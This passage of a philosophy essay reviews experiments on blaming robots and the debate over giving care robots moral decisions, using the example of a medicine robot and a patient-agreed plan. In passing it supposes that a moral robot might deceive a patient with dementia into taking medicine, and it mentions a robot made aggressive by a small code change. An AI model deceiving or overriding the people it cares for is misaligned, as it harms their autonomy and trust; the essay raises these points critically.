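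*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* objects that a general aversion to machine decisions should apply to every kind of decision, but people accept a disobedient robot nurse. This counts against a uniform aversion, though a weaker one could still be present in cases where something else outweighs it. People may also think that a hospital should never have let a robot make a decision and still have a view about what the robot should have decided, just as they do when a senior colleague wrongly leaves a trainee in charge.

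### Guilty minds and suggestive words

People who blame robots may be treating them as having minds that can be guilty. In criminal law, *mens rea* is the knowledge or intention that makes a harmful act a crime. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer told participants about a human, a company or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants gave similar judgments of the act's wrongness and the agent's blameworthiness in all three cases, and attributed similar mental states to each agent.

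Stuart and Kneer let participants say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in the sense that a thermostat "knows" a room is cold, but participants were unwilling to weaken their claim in this way. This is some evidence that people mean what they say about robots' knowledge. However, someone who thinks a robot really knows where the wall is may mean only that it has stored information that guides what it does. Johnson and Himma would not accept this as the knowledge a moral agent needs, and we can't tell from the participants' answers which kind of knowledge they meant.

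People normally blame someone more if a risk leads to harm than if nothing happens, but participants unexpectedly blamed the robot less when the harm occurred. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people become wary of blaming a machine once there is a victim, because blaming it might excuse the humans responsible.

The result is hard to reconcile with *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), which reports that in over 80 experiments people judged machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, people should have judged the robot more harshly when the outcome was bad. The scenarios differ in many ways, and Stuart and Kneer's finding may turn out to be unusual, but the claim that people judge machines by results is at best a rough generalization.

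The 2022 study also tested why people judge humans and machines differently. It varied how much agency a machine seemed to have, such as the ability to plan and act, and how much experience, such as the ability to feel. People judged machines more like humans when the machines seemed to have more agency, but not when they seemed to have more experience. Participants in the third mine experiment were likewise willing to blame robots that they thought had hardly any capacity for fear, pain or pleasure. These results make it harder to argue that ordinary people treat feeling as a condition of blame, though they don't refute Véliz, whose claim is about what moral agents need.

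Describing a robot in mental terms can lead people to attribute to it the mental states that researchers then ask about. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments that compared good and bad consequences of the same agent's actions. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed these terms and clarified the question about responsibility, the result reversed, and participants attributed more intention and praise for good consequences, for both humans and robots. Because the researchers also changed the question, it isn't certain that removing the mental terms caused the reversal.

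The mine story describes the robot in mental terms. The robot "notices" the miners, "determines" what will happen and "decides" what to do. The story uses the same verbs for the repairman, which makes the comparison fair in one way, but participants have already read that the robot makes decisions when they judge it. Their answers are therefore much better evidence of how they would judge a robot that makes decisions than of whether they would think a real robot in a mine had made one.

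### Sharing the blame with people

Most of these experiments ask participants about one agent at a time, whereas real accidents with robots also involve manufacturers, owners and users. Critics such as Balogh fear that blaming robots will let these people escape blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarizes a study in which participants read about real cases, such as software that attached racist labels to photographs, and rated how much they blamed the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Sometimes the description gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants who saw the AI as having a more humanlike mind tended to blame it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they tended to assign less to the company.

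Having a hobby does not make software more responsible for a racist label, so irrelevant details apparently influenced these people. The result also supports the earlier suspicion that a manufacturer could benefit from giving its robot a sad face. However, if researchers ask participants to divide a fixed amount of blame, any blame assigned to the machine must be taken from someone else. Philosophers who think several parties can each be fully to blame would reject that question. Rating each party separately is a better test of whether people really excuse the company.

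Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found a similar trade-off in blame between interacting humans and autonomous machines. The more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. In all three studies, people blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and judged machines no more harshly or leniently than humans. The results for the mine and the rescue at sea were much less simple. Those dilemmas set one norm against another, and people may judge humans and machines differently mainly when it is unclear what the agent should have done.

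Experiments on traffic accidents have produced conflicting results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one experiment in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it. In the second experiment, people also blamed the designers more, so part of the harsher judgment may have been directed at humans.

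People can hold a machine partly responsible without seeing it as an independent agent. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* describes research from LMU Munich on people making decisions with an AI assistant's help. Participants called the assistant a mere tool but still held it partly responsible for the outcome, which they did not do with an instrument without AI. They also gave the assistant more credit for successes than blame for failures.

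People may hold two conflicting views and express one or the other depending on the question. This seems more likely than that they were using "responsible" in the sense that ice is responsible for a fall, because that sense would apply equally to the other instrument if it contributed as much. Conflicting views could also explain why a nurse says that the medicine robot is only a machine and complains a minute later that it should have known better.

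### Partial moral agency

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) is the broadest survey of this research, covering 36 studies of robots, drones and other AI. Few of these studies measured perceived moral agency directly, because direct measures are recent, so the review also relies on indirect signs such as blame. It finds that several factors increase perceived moral agency or create the conditions for it. These include features of the machine, such as its appearance, humanlike behaviour and how researchers present it; characteristics of the people judging it, such as age; and the setting, such as their culture or a military or high-stakes situation.

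Tok and colleagues conclude that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. This is a fair description of the averages, and it agrees with Robovie's place between a human and a vending machine, but it could describe at least three situations. Each person might think that a robot is less than a full moral agent. Some people might treat it as a full agent and others as a mere tool. Or people might grant it some parts of moral agency, such as the ability to do wrong, but not others, such as the ability to deserve blame. Participants' explanations in the mine experiments support the last two, because a third of participants rejected blame altogether and about half as many rejected wrongness.

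Blame is also an unreliable sign of perceived moral agency because a high blame rating may express frustration or a wish that somebody would fix the machine. People swear at printers and kick cars, and researchers don't take this to show that they regard these machines as moral agents. A low rating doesn't show that people see no moral agency either, since they sometimes withhold blame because they have considered an agent's reasons and found them good.

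Researchers have largely not tested Malle and Scheutz's hypothesis that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and one other element of moral competence. To test it, they would have to vary whether a robot appears to have norms and see whether blame changes. In the mine experiments, they varied the robot's body and its decision instead.

### What short stories leave out

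The mine and sea-rescue scenarios take only a minute or two to read. Because they are so short, researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same, which would be hard to do in a care home. But they also leave out much of what people would normally consider. Participants know for certain what each choice will lead to and that the robot knows it too, whereas after a real accident people would first ask whether the robot's sensors had worked.

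Participants in online experiments also usually know the robot only from a paragraph they have just read, and may fall back on films when judging it. A patient who has lived with a medicine robot for a year has seen it make mistakes, may have grown fond of it, and knows whether it usually does what she asks. When it calls a nurse against her wishes, she will draw on all of this to judge it. People's ideas about robots will also change as robots become more familiar, so a result from 2015 may not hold for people who now talk to language models every day.

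*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* replaces trolley problems with everyday dilemmas, which helps because these are closer to what companion robots will actually face. It also mentions an experiment in which participants who didn't already know the dilemma blamed a robot more if it expressed uncertainty than if it seemed certain. If this holds up in homes and hospitals, manufacturers will have a reason to build robots that sound confident. But a doctor would want a medicine robot to say so if it was unsure whether a patient had swallowed her tablet.

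What people say about a robot may also differ from what they do about it. The Robovie experiment is valuable because the students argued with the robot of their own accord, not in answer to a question. A care home could go further by recording, over several months, whether nurses and relatives complain to the robot, to each other or to management, and whether anyone stops checking a room because the robot is supposed to be watching it. These records would show whether blaming a robot in practice takes any blame away from the people who bought and supervise it, though they would not give neat comparisons between humans and robots.

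### From blame to moral agency

If moral agency depends on what a robot is like, a robot does not become a moral agent because many people blame it. Their judgements could still be evidence of its capacities if they knew the robot well, as people can know an animal. But most participants in these experiments knew only what the researchers had told them about the robot, so their answers could not be evidence of any capacity that the researchers had not already described.

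The variation in people's answers is another reason for caution. In the photo-labelling study, describing an AI as having a hobby could make it seem a better target for blame, even though the software had done the same thing. On the standard view, and on most functionalist views, at least some of those judgements must be mistaken. A philosopher who thinks that moral status arises from relationships could reply that the descriptions created different relationships. This reply would be more convincing if people stood by the difference after learning its cause, but most would probably be embarrassed that a hobby had affected how they assigned blame for a racist label.

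Experiments are more useful against claims about what people believe or how they use words. For instance, a philosopher might say that the ordinary notion of blame applies only to beings with feelings, so anyone who blames an unfeeling robot is misusing the word. Many participants did blame such robots, which is evidence against this claim but not against the view that people talk this way and shouldn't.

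The findings also bear on Danaher's prediction that people will look for culprits. Many people seem quite ready to give the robot some of the blame, which might make them less eager to find a human scapegoat. It might equally lead them to blame a negligent care home less than it deserves. But participants in the experiments assigned blame by moving a slider, which had no consequences for them. A family that gives a robot 40 points out of 100 for a missed heart tablet may still want to take somebody to court.

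## Whether social robots should be given moral decisions

Which choices a care home should leave to its medicine robot depends on what people gain and lose when the robot makes them. Knowing whether the robot is a moral agent would not settle the question. Nobody would let a visitor to the ward decide whether a patient can skip her heart tablet, even though the visitor is a moral agent. But it may be sensible to let a timer determine when a nurse comes, although a timer has no moral agency.

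In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in detail against moral robots, by which they mean robots that reason morally about a situation without a person's input at the time. These are roughly Moor's explicit ethical agents. They examine seven reasons for building such robots and reject them all. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) give seven separate replies, which often conflict. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2021) defend moral robots for some purposes and settings but not all.

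### Whether robots will need moral reasoning anyway

Wallach, Scheutz and others think moral robots are inevitable, because robots will increasingly work where their actions can harm people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that almost any device can harm someone. If harm includes leaking personal data, even a kettle connected to the internet would need moral reasoning. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home is in such a situation, but its trainers only need to make it safe and reliable. Similarly, the program Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that someone is having a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

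Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, objects that Corti only supports a person doing the job. If a person needs moral judgement to do a job, automating the whole job hands that judgement to the machine too. People could forbid this, but Fossa thinks it naive to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds.

Fossa is right about whole jobs, but employers can divide a job. For example, a care home can automate reminders and have a nurse handle refusals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore have the better case on whether moral robots are inevitable, and Formosa and Ryan concede that inevitability wouldn't make them desirable anyway. Poulsen himself prefers to say that a shortage of carers will make them necessary. The shortage is a good reason to automate more of the work, but it doesn't improve a robot's judgement.

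Another argument is that engineers cannot foresee everything a complex robot will do, so the robot must be able to govern itself morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such machines operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but its moves can't hurt anyone.

Formosa and Ryan reply that self-driving cars have to share the road with everybody. They discuss Robbins's later idea of "envelopment", enclosing a machine's work so that nothing unexpected can interfere, as a dishwasher encloses the dishes. Enveloping self-driving cars would require zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan think this could lead to deaths, because people would keep driving themselves everywhere else.

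Makers can't enclose a care robot the way they enclose a dishwasher, because it works with people, but they can limit what it is able to do. ElliQ's makers, for example, gave it no access to financial data. It is also doubtful that moral reasoning would make robots more predictable, because a robot that weighs the considerations afresh each time may be harder to predict than one with fixed responses.

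The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, gives a better version of the argument. AlphaGo is unpredictable but needs no morality. He argues that a machine needs morality when it can learn about any subject and act freely in the world, because it would then know how to cause harm without knowing that harm is bad. This is a serious reason to give general-purpose robots some moral guidance, but it has little force for a robot that can only fetch tablets, speak and call a nurse.

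### Safe robots and the refused tablet

People usually deal with dangerous devices by adding safety features or limiting their use. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want engineers to treat robots the same way, making them safe and reliable without giving them moral reasoning. They would call these machines "safe robots", because they think the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them.

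Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

- Someone will come to harm if the robot does nothing, for example because she has fallen into a river.
- The robot can protect one person only at the expense of another.
- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to decide.

They add that a robot needs moral reasoning in these situations only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. Their example of the third kind is a patient who refuses her medicine. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure she always takes it.

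Fossa imagines a more extreme case, in which a robot feeds a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot goes on feeding her. Most people would think the robot is wronging her, even though it is working safely.

These cases show that safety can't be a robot's only aim. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins seem to agree, since they say that ethics is about more than safety. But the cases do not show that the robot has to do the moral reasoning. A designer could program Fossa's robot to stop when a competent patient refuses food. Rosas thinks the care robots of 2019 needed only rules of the form "if these are the facts, do this". The programmers use moral principles to write the rules, and the robot only has to establish the facts.

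The medicine robot is a good test of this. Suppose a patient and her doctor agree on a plan before the robot starts work.

| What the patient does | What the robot does under the plan |
|---|---|
| Refuses a vitamin pill | Records the refusal and leaves her alone |
| Refuses a painkiller | Offers it once more after an hour |
| Refuses her heart tablet | Tells her that it is calling a nurse, and calls at once |
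| Says that she wants to stop a treatment for good | Stops reminding her and asks the doctor to visit |
| Gives a reason that the plan doesn't cover | Passes her words on to a nurse |

This plan settles most conflicts between the patient's safety and her refusals. It may do so better than a robot that weighs them on the spot, because the patient helped make the decision when nobody was in a hurry. The Andersons handle a similar case in much the same way. If a patient asks for a fourth glass of wine and the doctor has told the robot to report heavy drinking, they expect the robot to contact the doctor rather than fetch the wine.

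The plan works less well if the patient's wishes change. She may have agreed in March that the robot should always call a nurse, then ask it in June not to report a refusal. If the robot follows the old plan, it overrides what she wants now, but if it follows the new request, it may be obeying someone who is confused. It takes judgement to tell a real change of mind from confusion, and the designer can keep that judgement out of the robot's hands only by sending every such request to a person. The patient then loses some privacy, though she could agree to this when she makes the plan.

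A person must also be available. On a ward, a nurse can usually come within minutes, which is soon enough in most cases where a patient refuses a tablet. Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on the example of self-driving cars, which may have less than a second to choose between two collisions, but this tells us little about most of what social robots do. Their case is stronger for a robot that looks after someone who lives alone. The designer can still decide beforehand whom the robot should call if the nurse doesn't answer, but a robot with more tasks will more often face situations that no plan covers.

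Poulsen suggests combining the two approaches by having a robot put safety first and adapt to its user's values only where safety allows. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes over when she is about to hit someone. This works well because the person in her way has not agreed to be hit. But it would work badly in medicine, because a robot that always put safety first could never accept a patient's refusal of an important drug, even though she is mainly risking her own health.

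Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are therefore largely right that a medicine robot can do without moral reasoning, but "safe robot" is a poor name for it. A robot that follows the plan sometimes lets a patient do something unsafe because she has a right to, so its designers have to consider much more than safety.

### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists expect the public to trust robots more if robots have moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what people would be trusting. If people are to trust the algorithm, its developers should open it to scrutiny; if the designers, they need a code of conduct; and if the development process, it needs standards and certificates. None of these measures requires the robot to reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it is inconsistent to say that robots are too complex to predict and then ask people to trust them.

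Those who reply mostly concede the point. Formosa and Ryan distinguish trusting something because it is predictable from trusting someone because we understand why she acts as she does. A moral robot might gain the second kind of trust and lose some of the first. It might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust counts neither for nor against moral robots.

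Winfield, who also contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, doubts that moral reasoning would increase trust, and points out that only field trials could show whether it does. He wants an elderly person to be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. A robot with an agreed plan could answer this more precisely than one that judges each case as it arises. Since many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, advertising a robot's moral reasoning might make them trust it less.

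Poulsen is more optimistic. In a study he ran with a colleague, 102 participants found a care robot acceptable if it tried to respect its user's values. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish what people accept from what is acceptable. For example, people accept phones that track where they go, but that doesn't make the tracking right.

Moral reasoning might also stop people from misusing robots. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. A robot that could evaluate his request might refuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car won't start because it detects alcohol on her breath.

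Formosa and Ryan answer that a car with a fixed rule is no better than one that could take the danger into account. This is true, but a third design would let the driver override the lock and explain herself afterwards, which would leave the decision to the person who knows most about the situation.

In another of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples, a person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely, a philosopher who also contributed to the reply, thinks the right response depends on the robot's purpose. If the robot is only there to extend its owner's reach, it should fetch the wine, as a grabbing tool would. If she has accepted a robot to look after her health, she has agreed to some interference, and the robot may refuse. But if she is dying and her care is meant to keep her comfortable, the wine may do her more good than harm. Neely takes this complexity as a reason to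 give care robots moral reasoning, but it seems an equally good reason to ask the patient and her doctor what they want the robot to do about alcohol.

Unclear cases like these don't show that robots should obey orders that are clearly wrong. If a visitor tells a medicine robot to give a patient a second sleeping tablet, the robot should refuse, and a fixed limit on doses is enough to ensure that it does. A fixed limit helps less against a visitor who disguises a theft as a series of innocent errands, so the argument from misuse is stronger for robots that can do many things. Even in those robots, moral reasoning adds a risk. Vanderelst and Winfield made an ethical robot aggressive by changing less than one line of code.

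### Whether robots would judge better than people

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips wrote that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. A robot doesn't get tired or favour its friends. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a robot could be morally better than us only if there were moral truths to measure it against, and philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist or can be known. They add that good moral judgement may require emotions.

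The objection about moral truth seems too strong. Hospital staff can tell that one nurse has better judgement than another without settling whether morality is objective. Rosas similarly replies that people who accept human rights already agree on a good deal that robots could share, even if they disagree about what to do when rights conflict. Formosa and Ryan, like Semler, think a robot might manage without emotions.

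But it doesn't follow that any robot is in fact better. Formosa and Ryan imagine a driver who must hit either a child or a tree and can only react by instinct. A self-driving car might have time to weigh what is at stake, but this helps only if people have made sure that it weighs the right things. Winfield, who built one of the few ethical robots, wrote in 2019 that such machines were in no sense better at moral reasoning than humans. Language models now write moral advice that many readers prefer to a person's, but this is weak evidence of how well a robot would act on a hospital ward.

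Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry about deskilling, in which people lose their moral skills because machines make their decisions for them. Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates's fear that writing would make people forgetful, and says nobody has shown that fear to be true. Neely points out that people with calculators still do some arithmetic themselves.

These comparisons are not very reassuring. Calculators hardly ever make mistakes, so it matters little if the people who use them get worse at arithmetic. A nurse who hears about only the refusals that a robot classifies as urgent gets less practice in noticing when a patient's reasons have changed, and she has to catch the robot's errors. Formosa and Ryan recommend caution in care work for this reason, though they think people could keep up their moral skills in other relationships and even through video games. They also say it would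 be perverse to keep making worse decisions just for the practice. That is a good reply if the robot's decisions are better, but Formosa and Ryan don't yet have evidence that they are.

The last reason for building moral robots is that it may improve our understanding of morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that programming an ethical theory teaches us little about human morality, because emotion, our evolutionary past and irrelevant features of a situation influence people's actual judgements. Their critics have the stronger case here. The Andersons say that MedEthEx found a principle in ethicists' verdicts that nobody had explicitly stated before. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether an algorithm could capture morality, and trying to write one is a reasonable way to find out.

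This is a reason to do research, however, not to put moral robots in care homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium only on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, so that academics can study the issues while the public is protected. All the contributors to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues consider the research worthwhile, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Winfield thought the moratorium premature in 2019, because companies had not started to develop such robots for sale. The moratorium would be difficult to apply now, because a robot with a language model can discuss ethics whatever its maker says about it, and a company could comply by removing the claim from its advertisements.

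### How far ethicists disagree

TU Delft's *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents* describes a survey in which Andreia Martinho, Poulsen and two colleagues asked scholars of ethics, particularly the ethics of AI, four questions about these machines. Should people develop them, and how? Do they have moral agency? What will their role in society be? The researchers used Q-methodology, in which participants rank a set of statements by how far they agree with them, and a statistical analysis then groups participants with similar rankings. They found five perspectives:

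1. Machine ethics is the way forward.
2. Ethical verification is safe and sufficient.
3. Machines should be morally uncertain and rely on human values, to avoid a moral dystopia.
4. Humans are exceptional, and machines cannot moralize.
5. Machines can be objective and would be superior moral agents.

The second perspective is close to the proposal for safe robots, the fourth to Johnson's view, and the fifth to Gips's hope. The survey confirms that people do not simply divide into supporters and opponents, since someone who thinks machines can never be moral agents might still want engineers to build human values into them. But Q-methodology is designed to identify which combinations of opinions exist, not how common they are, so the survey does not show that the five perspectives are equally common.

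*Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature from the perspective of social robotics. One reviewer searched Google Scholar, followed up citations and selected 13 papers, three of which mainly define artificial moral agents. Of the ten more recent papers, only Formosa and Ryan's openly supports developing these agents, while two oppose it and seven are neutral. These counts are weak evidence of the balance of opinion because the sample is small and only one person reviewed the literature.

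The review is more useful on normative lock-in, a risk that van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not discuss. Reiter and colleagues warn that developers could build one set of moral priorities into machines and make it hard for society to change them later. If one company supplied robots to most care homes, its ranking of privacy and safety could become the standard for patients without their knowledge. A nurse with unusual priorities affects far fewer people, and her colleagues can challenge her.

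Some of the review's examples count against its argument. It says that programs that help nurses assess patients and help judges evaluate evidence have succeeded, and that this shows a need for artificial moral agents. But these programs advise the people who make the decisions, so they suggest, as Corti does, that machines can be useful without taking over moral decisions. Reiter and colleagues end up with a similar view, that artificial moral agents may be most suitable as aids to human ethical reasoning.

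### Decisions that should stay with people

The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, one of the two opponents in the review, argues that robots should not be given roles that need moral judgement. As Reiter and colleagues report her argument, machines don't care about human lives and can only make decisions as if they did, so words like "ethical" and "moral" do not properly apply to them. People also help create or train every robot, so however independently it works afterwards, they remain responsible for what it does and cannot pass this responsibility on to the machine.

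People are right to rely on a smoke alarm even though it doesn't care about anyone, so a robot's lack of caring is not by itself a reason to keep moral decisions from it. Sharkey's point about caring matters if caring helps someone to decide well. A nurse who cares about a patient may notice, without being told to look for this, that the patient has been refusing her tablets since her husband died. A robot might learn to detect the same pattern, but somebody would have to check that it did.

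Responsibility gives a better reason for Sharkey's conclusion. If staff must answer for a decision, they should be able to make it, or at least understand and change it. Leaving the decision to a robot makes this harder and risks a responsibility gap. But nearly every role in a care home needs some moral judgement, even bringing people their lunch, so applying Sharkey's rule to whole roles would keep robots out of care almost entirely. The rule would work better if it applied to particular decisions, such as whether to override a refusal.

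Sharkey's argument depends on what robots lack, but Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that some decisions should stay with humans even if robots become genuine moral agents. She supposes that future machines reason well about morality and respond to moral reasons, but feel nothing. One might object that it would then make no difference whether a human or a machine decides. We would be indifferent between two equally good human doctors, so preferring the human to the machine looks like prejudice in favour of our own species.

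Semler rejects this view without claiming that humans make better decisions. She argues that because these machines lack consciousness, they are not moral patients, unlike humans, and do not feel emotions but have at most something that works like an emotion. In her view, these differences matter in relationships and for some forms of responsibility.

Suppose a patient is deciding whether to give up a treatment that might prolong her life, and wants someone to decide with her. A robot that feels nothing might understand every consideration and recommend the same choice as a nurse who has known her for years. But the patient may want to share the decision with someone who will miss her. If the choice turns out to be a mistake, her family may want whoever helped make it to feel remorse, which the robot could express but not feel.

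This argument is convincing for decisions in which the patient wants companionship as well as a good answer, but less so when accuracy matters most. If a robot were much better than nurses at recognizing when a refusal was dangerous, few patients would accept a greater risk to have someone with feelings decide. Semler claims only that humans should make some moral decisions, which is most plausible for decisions with no clearly right answer, where greater accuracy would add little.

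Semler takes a stricter view in her thesis. She argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to current AI systems, even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because they only produce behaviour where there should have been a moral action. This does not seem to rule out the medicine robot with an agreed plan, because when it calls a nurse about the heart tablet, it carries out a decision the patient and her doctor have already made. Semler's objection would apply if the patient asked the robot not to tell her daughter about the refusal, the plan didn't mention the daughter, and the care home had left the robot to decide.
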